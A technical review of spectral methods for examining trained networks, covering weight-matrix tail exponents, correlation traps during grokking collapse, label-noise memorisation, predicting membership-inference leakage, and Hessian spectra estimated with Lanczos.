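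One of the baselines does set rates by layer type, using ratios found by a search guided by sharpness. Its perplexity for the 135-million-parameter model was 18.54, worse than with a uniform rate. This is some evidence in favour of α, but the baseline's ratios were not the ones the α rule produces. The missing control is to record the average rate the rule gives each type of layer and train a new model with those rates, without measuring a spectrum. If the new model did as well, α would be a convenient way to find good rates, but not a necessary one.

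He and colleagues also found that their method lowered α in every type of layer, and they link this to the better perplexity. But the method trained most layers at higher learning rates, and Kothapalli and colleagues showed in student–teacher experiments that higher rates lower α by themselves. The fall in α is therefore not independent evidence that a lower α caused the improvement.

### Pruning

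*AlphaPruning* (2024) uses the same exponents to decide what share of each layer's weights to remove from a language model. Berlyand and colleagues' most successful method likewise used the spectrum to set a budget for each layer. Here too, controls with random pruning ratios, inverted ratios, and fixed ratios for each layer type separate the effect of α from that of layer type.

Robust layers make α a less reliable guide for pruning. Layers 3 to 5 of the MNIST networks had an α between 4.1 and 4.2, close to the network average, yet the networks barely needed these layers' trained values. A rule that protects layers because they look well trained would keep unneeded weights in these layers. It would also have no reason to protect layer 1, which had the highest α and was the only layer the network could not do without. Resetting or pruning each layer in turn and measuring the loss on ordinary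 text would reveal both mistakes, but this requires running the model.

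## Signs of overfitting and memorisation in the weights

Resetting a layer shows how much a network depends on it, but not whether the network has overfitted. The generalisation gap would help to show that, but someone without the training set can measure only the accuracy on new examples. Several papers from 2026 look for the missing information in the spectra, using outliers that remain after shuffling the weights, the exponent of the tail, or the stable rank.

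### Finding a correlation trap

Correlation traps, the large outliers that survive shuffling, come from the values of a layer's entries and not from their arrangement. Martin and Hinrichs proposed in SETOL that they signal overfitting. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, set out the procedure that WeightWatcher follows for each layer:

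1. Shuffle the entries of the trained matrix W at random.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of X for the shuffled matrix.
3. Fit a Marchenko–Pastur curve to their bulk, which gives an upper edge.
4. Count the eigenvalues that lie above the edge by more than the Tracy–Widom scale.

Pure noise in the 4,000 by 1,000 layer would exceed this cut-off about one time in twenty, so in a model with many layers only eigenvalues far above the edge deserve attention.

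A single extreme weight can produce a trap if it passes the detection threshold for planted signals, which is about 20 standard deviations in a 784 by 200 layer. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) prove that a weight produces a trap if its square divided by N exceeds the bulk edge, which takes about 42 standard deviations in this layer. They equate this condition with the planted-signal threshold, but it is only sufficient, and weights between the two thresholds also produce outliers. In the networks they trained, traps usually came from several fairly large weights acting together.

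### Training far past success

In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly but does badly on new ones, and its test accuracy jumps only after much more training. Prakash and Martin continued training long after the jump. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned from only 1,000 MNIST digits. They multiplied its initial weights by 8, used no weight decay in the main runs, and made 10 million updates, so the network saw each image about two million times.

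Test accuracy peaked after about a million updates and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. A one-layer transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113 also lost test accuracy after its peak. (The abstract says that test accuracy "collapses back to chance", but chance is 10% for digits and below 1% for the sums.)

| Stage | MNIST: mean α | MNIST: traps in the two hidden layers | Addition: test accuracy | Addition: mean α | Addition: mean traps per layer |
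|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised, before the jump | 4.0 | 0 and 0 | 40% | 4.1 | 0 |
| Best test accuracy | 2.9 | 0 and 0 | 97% | 2.0 | 0 |
| After the collapse | 1.1 | 7.5 and 1 | 68% | 3.9 | 4.9 |

Traps appeared in both networks only when test accuracy fell. This is the most useful result in the table, because the memorised and collapsed stages both have perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy. The exponent α differs between these stages for MNIST, but in the addition network it returns almost to its starting value. Prakash and Martin warn that the traps may make α unreliable in collapsed layers.

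Their interpretation of α is also flexible. They associate α below 2 with overfitting, but four of the addition network's eight layers were below 2 when it got 97% of new sums right. They respond that this network overfits at every stage, which means the rule predicts little. On MNIST, accuracy peaked at an average α of 2.9 instead of the ideal 2.

Adding a weight decay of 0.01 to the MNIST run reduced the traps to two in the first hidden layer and one in the second. Test accuracy fell only slightly from its peak and then held steady, while α levelled off near 2. Weight decay therefore both reduced the traps and prevented the collapse in test accuracy. Since some traps remained, a network can have traps and still generalise well.

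Prakash and Martin found the same sequence in a third setting, an eight-layer transformer in the style of GPT-2. The model learned invented facts about 2,000 entities and had to combine pairs of these facts into new ones. Traps appeared near the lowest test loss, and their number rose as test accuracy declined. Repeating the shuffle or changing the random seed slightly changed the counts and timing but not the order of events.

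Multiplying a whole layer by a constant moves its eigenvalues and its edge together, so it does not create or remove traps. In an MNIST run with a different weight scale, however, the overall norm of the weights also revealed the collapse, averaging 17.5 in the memorised stage, 16.8 at the peak and 27.6 after the collapse. The advantage of traps is that an examiner can expect a healthy layer to have none, whereas nobody knows the right norm for an unfamiliar network.

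### What a trap does to a network

The collapsed MNIST network shows how a trap can cause harm. Prakash and Martin gave it images of random noise with the same mean and variance as the digits, and it classified almost all of them as 5. When they replaced the trap direction in the first layer with a random vector, the network's bias towards 5 on real digits shrank considerably. Traps they removed usually came back when training resumed.

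After the collapse, the first layer's largest weight in magnitude was about −14.8. This is roughly 90 times the standard deviation of the initial weights, far above the 20 times needed. The layer's leading singular vector looked like an 8 when drawn as an image, and Prakash and Martin conclude that the network had memorised a typical training digit. The replacement experiment is good evidence that this direction mattered, but it is unclear why a pattern like an 8 would lead the network to predict so many 5s.

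Some traps have no effect, and Prakash and Martin test for these using only random inputs. They replace one trap with a random vector and run the original and altered models on the same inputs, which are random tokens for the transformers and Gaussian noise for the image network. Then they compare the two models' output probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the outputs agree and at most 0.69. For example, if the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the altered one gives 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10.

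Within each model, replacing the traps with the highest divergence changed test accuracy the most. A divergence near zero is therefore reasonable evidence that a trap is benign. A high divergence does not show that a trap lowers accuracy, because Prakash and Martin count a trap as harmful if replacing it "improves or hurts the test accuracy". For most traps, replacement lowered accuracy further or made little difference. Many active traps apparently supported the network's remaining performance, and the random-input test cannot distinguish them from traps that reduce it. Divergences also cannot be compared across models.

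### The claim about gpt-oss

Prakash and Martin also report a large number of traps in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two language models whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025. In their February paper, they report many layers with α below 2. They suggest that large models may be overfitting their training data in harmful ways.

They measured no loss of generalisation in either model. Neither paper gives a test accuracy for gpt-oss, a comparison with an earlier checkpoint, or counts for other large language models that would show whether the numbers are unusual. They also do not report running the random-input test on gpt-oss, although the test needs no data. Prakash and Martin call the counts "screening evidence only" and warn against using them as general scores of quality or safety.

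Large language models can have extreme weights for ordinary reasons. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few outlier weights, fewer than 0.001% of the total, severely damaged the BERT language model, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that some individual weights are critical in the OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but finds that a weight's large size alone does not show that it is critical.

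Outlier weights may also matter more in larger models. *LegoLM* (2026) describes a compression method that makes weights share values. Applying it to every weight worsened GPT-2 small by 23%, GPT-2 medium by 80% and Mistral-7B by more than a million per cent. When the outliers were exempt, all three models worsened by less than 0.2%. None of these papers includes a count of traps, so they do not explain the gpt-oss results, but they are a reason not to assume that extreme weights are a defect.

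An MNIST network trained two million times on each of 1,000 images is also a poor proxy for a language model, because language models usually train on most of their text only a few times.

### Wrong labels and the tail

Randomly changing training labels gives more control over memorisation, because the experimenter knows what share of the labels the network can only memorise. In *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, Loftus (2026) trained MNIST networks with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 neurons at 21 noise levels, from no random labels to all random, with three runs at each level. Loftus estimated the tail index α from the largest tenth of the eigenvalues of the 512 by 256 layer.

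Loftus then fitted a straight line between α and test accuracy on 20 of the levels, predicted the accuracy at the remaining one, and repeated this for every level. The predictions had an R² of 0.984. The best norm reached only 0.149, even though it was taken from whichever layer correlated best with accuracy.

The networks trained on true and random labels differed most clearly in how many directions training had changed. In the first layer, 6.4% of the eigenvalues lay above the noise edge after training on true labels, compared with 76% after training on random ones. The exponent fell from 6.5 before training to 2.1 with true labels and 3.5 with random labels. The 6.5 matches the Hill formula without its added 1, so these exponents are probably one lower than WeightWatcher's would be. A rule for recognising ten digits needs only a few strong directions, whereas fitting arbitrary answers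 requires separate adjustments for many examples. Staats and colleagues also found that networks trained on random labels depend on far more of their singular values. However, Loftus computed the noise edge from the initial weights, so someone with only the final weights could not reproduce the outlier percentages exactly.

The relationship almost disappeared when the labels were correct and the training settings varied. Loftus trained three networks for each of 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay.

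| Predictor of test accuracy | R² as label noise varied | R² as training settings varied |
|---|---|---|
| α of one chosen layer | 0.984 | 0.167 |
| Effective rank of that layer | 0.750 | 0.094 |
| Norm of all weights | 0.044 | 0.219 |

The effective rank, like the stable rank, measures how evenly the eigenvalues are spread. Loftus explains that all the networks with clean labels learned the same pattern, so their differences affect the size of the weights more than the shape of the spectrum. Accuracy also varied only between 91.1% and 98.6%, which leaves little variation to predict, but the result was similarly weak on CIFAR-10, where accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 78.8%.

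Some of the failure may come from the measurement. In a layer with 64 columns, the top tenth of the spectrum contains only six eigenvalues. Changing the widths also changes the shapes of the matrices, which changes the exponent that pure noise would give. A better estimator might therefore do somewhat better, but the experiment shows that the line fitted to noisy labels can't be used for networks trained in different ways.

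Loftus also tested the method on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 that people relabelled, with known error rates. After calibration at five levels of artificial noise, the method estimated a noise level of about 9% to within 3 points, but underestimated a level of about 40% by roughly 9 points. Human errors follow patterns, since people confuse cats with dogs more often than with lorries. Calibration is the main obstacle for an outsider, who would need to train several networks of the same design on the same data, with a known share of wrong labels in each.

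The gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues did not show whether a network had learned a rule or memorised random labels. Loftus compared each gap with the next by dividing the smaller by the larger. The average ratio is about 0.53 for a random matrix and 0.39 for eigenvalues scattered independently. It was 0.53 before training and stayed there after training on either true or random labels. Thamm and colleagues had already found that the gaps in trained layers look like those of a random matrix, and this experiment found the same in networks that had memorised random labels.

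### Was this record in the training set?

Memorisation can also be a privacy problem. A membership inference attack tries to establish whether a particular record was in a model's training set. If the model is for cancer patients, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they have cancer. Research facilities that hold sensitive data may require this kind of attack as a test before they release a model.

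The strongest membership inference attacks need a lot of compute. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, trains many shadow models that imitate the target, some with a given record in their training data and some without. It then checks which group the target more closely resembles in its behaviour on that record. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, asked whether WeightWatcher's metrics could predict LiRA's success with less compute.

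The experiments used 44 fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and another 44 trained on Volkert, a table of 58,310 rows with 180 numerical features. The networks had between one and eight hidden layers of 512 to 4,096 neurons, and were trained with one of two learning rates and either no weight decay or a small amount. The attack used 64 shadow models. Its success was measured in two ways. The first is the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attacker. The second is how many training records the attacker identifies when it may wrongly flag only one in a thousand non-members. The table gives Spearman correlations with both measures.

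| Metric | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, Volkert | Strict test, CIFAR-10 | Strict test, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Mean α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

Stable rank was a better predictor of overall success than the generalisation gap on both datasets, although with 44 networks the difference between 0.60 and 0.54 could easily be due to chance. Combining the gap with the logarithm of the stable rank explained 82% of the variation in AUC on CIFAR-10 and 62% on Volkert, more than either did alone. On the strict test, log α-norm had the strongest correlation on CIFAR-10, but stable rank had a slightly stronger one on Volkert.

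Preen and Smith suspect that stable rank mostly measures the capacity of the network. A random square layer with n neurons has a stable rank of about n/4, so widening it from 512 to 4,096 neurons raises the value from 128 to 1,024 before any training. Larger networks can both classify better and memorise more, which would explain why stable rank also correlated with test accuracy, at 0.73 on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 on Volkert. Comparing stable rank with the width or the number of weights, both of which can be read from the model file, would settle the matter, but Preen and Smith do not report this comparison.

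They also tried to identify the riskiest networks, those where the attacker found at least 15 times as many members as guessing would on the strict test. Log α-norm separated these from the rest fairly well on both datasets, scoring 0.79 and 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. The generalisation gap scored 0.47 on CIFAR-10 but 0.79 on Volkert. A lower log α-norm went with more leakage on the strict test, although Martin and colleagues treat a low value as a sign of a better model.

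These are small networks without normalisation or dropout, all trained for 100 passes and attacked by one method. Preen and Smith did not check whether a predictor fitted on one dataset works on another. The metrics might help a facility that screens many similar models decide which to attack first, but a good score does not replace the attack.

### Memorisation or a different setup?

The exponent α does not consistently indicate memorisation. It was higher in networks that memorised random labels than in those that learned true ones, and higher in both of Prakash and Martin's networks before they grokked than at their best. After the collapse it was very low in one of these networks and high again in the other. A network with an α of 4 could therefore have only memorised, have collapsed, or be one of the many published models in the range that Martin and Mahoney consider healthy.

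Ordinary training choices move α over much of the same range. In the student–teacher experiments of Kothapalli and colleagues, changing the learning rate alone lowered it from about 2.5 to below 1.8. A developer can estimate label noise from α by holding such choices fixed and training a few reference networks, but an outsider with a single finished model usually cannot.

Correlation traps come closer to a usable signature because shuffling a layer's weights gives a baseline for that layer, whatever its shape. But they miss ordinary memorisation. The MNIST network that memorised its 1,000 training digits and did poorly on new ones had no traps, and its average α of 4.0 would also have been judged healthy.

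Traps can also appear in networks that work well, as the run with weight decay showed. Someone could also create them on purpose by using the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. Multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by 1,000 would give the layer some very large weights, and the largest of these would stand out after shuffling.

No one has tested whether traps distinguish overfitting from differences in training setup in general. Prakash and Martin varied little besides the length of training and the weight decay, and Loftus did not report trap counts. Counting traps in Loftus's networks, where both the label noise and the training settings are known, would take little work, and the results would be more convincing if they came from researchers other than WeightWatcher's developer. An examiner who finds traps in an open-weight language model can replace them one at a time and measure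 the loss on recent public text. Unlike the trap count, this shows whether each trap helps or hurts the model on new text.

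## The bulk and outliers of the Hessian

Replacing a trap shows how the loss responds to one change in the weights, whereas the spectrum of the Hessian shows in how many directions the loss curves sharply and in how many it is nearly flat. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10^18 entries, which would fill four million terabytes at four bytes each, so researchers estimate the spectrum from Hessian-vector products.

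### Multiplying by the Hessian without storing it

The product of the Hessian with a vector v is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. Two gradients, computed at nearby settings of the weights, are enough to estimate it:

Hess · v ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε

Here θ is the list of all weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and ε is a small step. In the two-weight network from the start, with both weights at 1, v = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1 give gradients of (0.1, 0.11) at θ + εv and (−0.1, −0.09) at θ − εv. Their difference divided by 0.2 is (1, 1), which is the first column of the Hessian. Automatic differentiation, which computes the gradients, can also give the Hessian-vector product exactly with a similar amount of computation.

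Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, use the two-gradient formula because it works on weights spread over many GPUs without collecting them in one place. For a Qwen language model with 32 billion parameters, one product took about 22 seconds on eight GPUs.

### From products to a spectrum

The Lanczos algorithm turns a series of such products into a small matrix T with similar eigenvalues:

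1. Choose a random starting vector of length 1.
2. Multiply the current vector by the Hessian.
3. Subtract the parts of the result that lie along the current and previous vectors. Record the size of the part along the current vector and the length of what remains.
4. Rescale the remainder to length 1, make it the current vector and return to step 2.

After m rounds, the recorded sizes form the diagonal of an m by m matrix T, and the recorded lengths fill the positions next to the diagonal. For the toy network with starting vector (1, 0), the first product is (1, 1). The part along (1, 0) has size 1, and the remainder (0, 1) has length 1. The second round gives another 1 for the diagonal. All four entries of T are then 1, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, the same as the Hessian's.

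In a large network, T has far fewer eigenvalues than the Hessian, and they approximate the Hessian's largest and smallest eigenvalues first. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature weights each eigenvalue of T by the squared first entry of its eigenvector, which estimates the share of the Hessian's eigenvalues that lie nearby. In the toy network both weights are one half, which correctly puts half of the eigenvalues at 2 and half at 0. The method works because a random starting vector has, on average, the same squared component along every eigenvector of the Hessian. Researchers usually average over several random starting vectors and smooth the weighted points into a curve.

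### Cost and sources of error

The running time is roughly the number of starts, times the number of steps, times the time for two gradient computations. Granziol and Juarev found that everything else in the algorithm added less than 2%. At 22 seconds per Hessian-vector product, 100 steps from one start would take about 37 minutes.

Numerical precision limits how small an eigenvalue the method can resolve. If ε is too large, the formula averages the curvature over a stretch of the loss surface, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate. Granziol and Juarev estimate that the best ε gives errors of about 10⁻⁵ with 32-bit numbers but about 10⁻² with bf16, a common 16-bit format. Errors of about 10⁻² would hide much of a bulk near zero.

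Rounding also makes the Lanczos vectors lose their perpendicularity, and T then contains "ghosts", repeated copies of eigenvalues the algorithm has already found. Storing every earlier vector and subtracting its component from each new one prevents this, but 90 steps then need as much memory as 90 copies of the model. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, keeps only three vectors and accepts the ghosts, since the estimated density was still accurate on synthetic matrices with known spectra. *HessFormer* (2025) applied the method to a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, but ghosts limited it to ten steps.

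A ghost eigenvalue can look like an extra outlier, so a count of outliers from Lanczos alone is unreliable. Papyan finds the few largest eigenvalues separately, by repeatedly multiplying a small set of vectors by the Hessian, and then runs Lanczos on the Hessian with those eigenvalues removed. The height of an outlier in the estimated density is also unreliable. With a single random starting vector, it depends on how much of that vector happens to lie along the outlier's eigenvector. These random variations average out over the millions of eigenvalues in the bulk.

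The choice of data adds further error because the loss is an average over examples, and for a large model no one uses all of them. *WinQ* (2026), for instance, estimates the spectrum of a language model's Hessian from 200,000 tokens of the model's training data.

### Two parts of the Hessian

A classifier with C classes turns an input into C scores, z₁ to z_C, and the loss ℓ compares the scores with the correct label. The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

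Hess = G + H

G = average over examples of JᵀSJ

H = average over examples of Σ (∂ℓ/∂z_c) · ∇²z_c

J contains the derivatives of the C scores with respect to all the weights, and S is the C by C matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the scores. G, the Gauss–Newton part, is the curvature that would remain if the scores were linear in the weights. H is the remainder, which comes from the curvature of the scores themselves. (Some papers use H for the whole Hessian and E for the remainder.)

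In the toy network, every entry of G is 1. H is zero because the network's answer is correct, which makes ∂ℓ/∂z zero. If the correct answer were 2 instead of 1, G would stay the same, but H would have 0 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. The Hessian's eigenvalues would change from 2 and 0 to 1 and 1, and H's eigenvalues would be 1 and −1. When the loss is convex in the scores, as the usual losses are, G has no negative eigenvalues, so any negative eigenvalues of the Hessian must come from H.

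More than 98% of G's eigenvalues are also exactly zero in an image classifier with 28 million weights trained on CIFAR-10. Each example adds at most C − 1 = 9 to G's rank, so the 50,000 training images give at most 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues.

### Outliers and classes in small networks

In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) computed the full Hessians of small networks before and after training. Most eigenvalues of the trained networks were close to zero, and a few were much larger. For data consisting of two clusters of points, there were two large eigenvalues whether the network had 18 weights or 434. Adding weights only added eigenvalues near zero. Widening the clusters until they overlapped, which made the task harder, made the two outliers much larger but did not change their number.

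This suggested that the outliers depend on the data and the bulk on the size of the network. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) tested the idea in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, using data with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 clusters, each a separate class. The number of eigenvalues above the visible gap matched the number of classes every time. In further experiments, the match depended on how they counted the outliers. For one network trained on five classes, cutting at the largest gap between neighbouring eigenvalues gave 2 outliers, and cutting at the largest ratio gave 17.

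Some negative eigenvalues remained long after the loss had stopped falling noticeably, so training had not reached a true minimum. They were much smaller in magnitude than the outliers. Sagun and colleagues took this as support for their argument that H becomes negligible late in training and G alone describes the Hessian.

### Larger image classifiers

Papyan tested both findings on VGG11, which has 28 million weights, trained on datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. The spectrum again had a bulk around zero and about as many outliers as classes. The outliers disappeared when he removed G from the Hessian, and the bulk shrank considerably when he removed H. G therefore produces the outliers, and H contributes most of the bulk's energy (roughly, its sum of squared eigenvalues).

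The argument that H is negligible did not hold in these networks. G grew early in training, peaked at about the time the training error stopped falling quickly, and then shrank until H was much larger than G. On test images, by contrast, the bulk of G was comparable to the bulk of the whole Hessian.

The overall size of the Hessian also differed clearly between training and test images. A plausible reason is that both parts shrink when a network is confident and correct, which happens more often on images it was trained on. The size of the eigenvalues that an examiner measures without the training set therefore depends partly on the choice of images.

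### The ten-class case

Papyan explains the number of outliers by rewriting G as an average over gradients. For each training image and each possible label, take the gradient that the loss would have if that label were the correct one. G is the second moment of these gradients, each weighted by the probability that the network gives the label. A second moment, unlike a covariance, does not subtract the mean, so groups of gradients with large means produce outliers. (In the same way, a random weight matrix with a non-zero mean has an outlier.)

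With ten classes of 5,000 images each, there are 500,000 such gradients. They form 100 groups, one for each pair of true and assumed label. In the ten groups where the two labels agree, the average gradient is close to zero once training has converged. The other 90 group averages form ten clusters of nine, one for each true class.

| Part of G | What it measures | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | The centres of the ten clusters | 10 |
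| Cross-class means | How the nine averages in each cluster differ from their centre | 80 |
| True-label means | The ten averages close to zero | 10 |
| Scatter within groups | Differences between images in the same group | The bulk |

The second row has 80 eigenvalues because each of the ten clusters has nine points, which spread around their centre in at most eight independent directions. The top ten eigenvalues stand out because the clusters are tight and far apart. One of these ten is often much larger than the rest, which Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, attributes to the average of all the gradients.

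Papyan checked the attribution by removing one part of G at a time from a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10. Removing the class means eliminated the ten outliers, removing the cross-class means eliminated a small separate group of eigenvalues, and removing the scatter eliminated the bulk. The small group lay below the bulk in this network, although it lies above the bulk in the general pattern he describes. An examiner should therefore expect ten outliers for ten classes, not a hundred.

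Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, tested three architectures on three datasets with 20 sample sizes, and two networks trained on ImageNet. The ten largest eigenvalues of G were close to the eigenvalues of a ten by ten matrix computed from the class means, which requires only averaged gradients and no Lanczos steps. Those of G were slightly larger, as expected for signals mixed with noise.

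In the ImageNet networks, the group averages clustered first by assumed label and later by true class. The change came around pass 10 of 350 for VGG16 and pass 18 for ResNet50.

An examiner learns little from the number of outliers, because it reflects the number of classes, which is already visible in the shape of the last layer. The size of the outliers relative to the bulk is more informative because it depends on how well the network separates the classes.

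### Random matrix models and where they fail

According to Papyan's summary, Pennington and Bahri (2017) assumed that the eigenvalues of G follow the Marchenko–Pastur law and those of H follow Wigner's semicircle law, its counterpart for symmetric random matrices. Their model predicts that, at points where the gradient is zero, the number of negative eigenvalues grows with the 3/2 power of the loss.

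Measured spectra depart from both assumptions. The largest eigenvalues of G come from class structure, which a purely random matrix does not have. The eigenvalues of H in VGG11 were almost perfectly symmetric about zero, as in a semicircle, but their density had power-law tails rather than a sharp edge. Papyan obtained exponents of 2.7 and 2.2 for the same matrix by estimating its spectrum in two ways, so the exact value means little. He judged the fits by how straight the plot was on logarithmic axes (an R² of 0.99). Thamm and colleagues showed that power laws fitted to weight spectra can fail stricter tests, and these fits could fail them too.

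Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, drops the assumption about the overall shape of the spectrum. He reports that the eigenvalues of real networks' Hessians are spaced locally like those of a random matrix, and derives results about Hessian spectra from that weaker assumption. The spacing of singular values in trained weight matrices also looks random, so spacing does not reveal what a network has learned in either case.

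### How batch size changes the spectrum

Batch size can affect the Hessian's spectrum both when a network is trained and when the Hessian is measured. Sagun and colleagues trained the same network on 1,000 MNIST images with batches of 10 and of 512, using the same learning rate and number of updates. The number of outliers was the same, but they were larger after training with batches of 512.

The number of examples used to measure the Hessian also affects which outliers are visible. According to Papyan, Granziol and colleagues model the measured Hessian as a few outliers plus a random symmetric matrix that represents the difference between the sample and the full population of data. If the eigenvalues of that noise follow a semicircle from −2s to 2s, a true eigenvalue λ is visible only if it is greater than s, and it then appears at λ + s²/λ. A similar threshold applies to planted signals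 in a weight matrix. Since s is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, the visible outliers can be calculated for different sample sizes. The table assumes that s is 0.5 for 100 examples and that the true eigenvalues are 1 and 0.4.

| Examples | Edge of the noise | Where 1 appears | Where 0.4 appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.00 | Hidden | Hidden |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 | Hidden |
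| 400 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.56 |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 1.02 | 0.44 |

A small sample hides the weaker outliers and makes the visible ones look larger. With 25 examples, the largest eigenvalue would be 2, double the true value, and would come entirely from noise. Baskerville's thesis includes a model of this kind in which only the sharpest directions of the true loss remain detectable after sampling. The semicircle describes the measured bulk poorly, so the numbers in the table are only illustrative. Repeating the measurement with more examples is a simple way to check whether an outlier is stable.

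### Language models

A language model is a classifier that chooses the next token, so it has one class for each token in its vocabulary. Papyan's analysis assumes equally common classes, so it may not apply to language, where some words are thousands of times more frequent than others. If the ten-class pattern did carry over, a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens would produce 8,192 large eigenvalues and about 67 million cross-class ones.

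Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, measured the spectrum of a model with a vocabulary of that size and about 168 million parameters, trained on 3 billion tokens of web text. They ran far more Lanczos steps than earlier studies of language models and resolved eigenvalues over six orders of magnitude. The spectrum often split into a power-law tail and a head whose size depended on the vocabulary. The head came mainly from the unembedding layer, the model's last matrix.

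The tail was the same for training batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and rescaling the Hessian the way Adam rescales its updates did not change it. Meterez and colleagues' exponent of about 1 appears to describe how eigenvalues fall with their rank, so that the 1,000th is about ten times the 10,000th. This corresponds to a density exponent α of about 2. Granziol and Juarev cite 2025 work by Tang and colleagues that also found power-law Hessian spectra, in image networks and in language models with fewer than a billion parameters.

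Evidence for larger models is much coarser. *HessFormer* covers 70 billion parameters and Granziol and Juarev up to 100 billion, but according to Meterez and colleagues, these studies used only about 10 to 20 Lanczos steps, which resolves the tails of the spectrum poorly. Ten steps produce ten eigenvalue estimates, so they cannot show a head of thousands of eigenvalues, though they can give a fair estimate of the largest eigenvalue and the overall spread. We don't know whether the size of the head also matches the vocabulary size in large commercial models.

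Using a separate Hessian for each layer would take less computation, but Granziol and Juarev report that approximations of this kind can have errors as large as the quantity being estimated, even for mid-sized language models. In the toy network, for example, each of the two weights has a curvature of 1 when treated separately, while the sharpness of the whole network is 2. For any network, the largest eigenvalue of a single layer's Hessian is only a lower bound on the sharpness, because it ignores the effect of changing several layers together.

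## What the Hessian spectrum says about training and generalisation

Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is 100, a learning rate of 0.019 gives a factor of −0.9 and the displacement shrinks, while 0.021 gives −1.1 and it grows. The learning rate must therefore stay below 2 divided by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which is called the sharpness. Researchers have used this limit to explain how quickly networks train and how sharp the solutions they reach are. They have also made bolder claims about generalisation and memorisation.

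### Outliers and training speed

A few very large eigenvalues slow learning in every other direction. At the highest stable learning rate, the error along a direction with eigenvalue 1 halves about every 35 steps if the largest eigenvalue is 100, and about every 350 steps if it is 1,000.

Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, tracked the Hessian spectra of ResNet and VGG classifiers during training, with and without batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, the largest eigenvalues were far above the bulk and training was slow. Batch normalisation brought these eigenvalues closer to the bulk. In a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation, almost all of the gradient's energy lay along the ten sharpest directions, and the gradient was nearly perpendicular to the path from the current weights to the final ones.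 The flat directions still mattered, because eigenvalues close to zero made up almost half of the sum of all absolute eigenvalues.

Batch normalisation usually computes its averages from the current batch. When Ghorbani and colleagues computed them from the whole training set instead, strong outliers appeared in the Hessian spectrum and the network trained much more slowly. The largest eigenvalue was about the same in both versions, so sharpness alone would not have distinguished them. This is good evidence that the size of the largest eigenvalues relative to the rest matters, although changing the averages could also slow training for other reasons.

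For someone examining a finished model, the finding is mainly useful as a warning that the class outliers described in the previous section may be faint because of batch normalisation rather than poor separation of the classes. Training speed matters little at that stage, and the model file already shows whether the network uses batch normalisation.

### Why sharpness settles near 2/η

Sharpness tends to rise during training, for reasons that theory has not yet explained. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained an image transformer on part of CIFAR-10 using full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η = 0.01. The sharpness reached 2/η = 200 at about step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction and the loss rose, but training did not diverge. The sharpness fell below 200, the oscillations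 died down, and the cycle started again. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

The sharpness falls because it varies from place to place. Suppose the weights are a distance x from the centre of the swings, along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

gradient at the centre + x · S · u + ½x² · ∇S

where S is the sharpness and ∇S is its gradient. The middle term drives the swings and averages out, because x changes sign at every step. The last term depends on x², so it does not average out. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so this term lowers the sharpness, and it does so faster when the swings are larger. Averaged over the swings, the network follows the loss downhill while the sharpness stays capped at 2/η. Cohen and colleagues derived an equation for this averaged path, and it predicted the long-run course of training accurately.

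Doubling the learning rate to 0.02 would halve the cap on sharpness to 100, so two networks trained on the same data can differ twofold in sharpness because of their learning rates alone.

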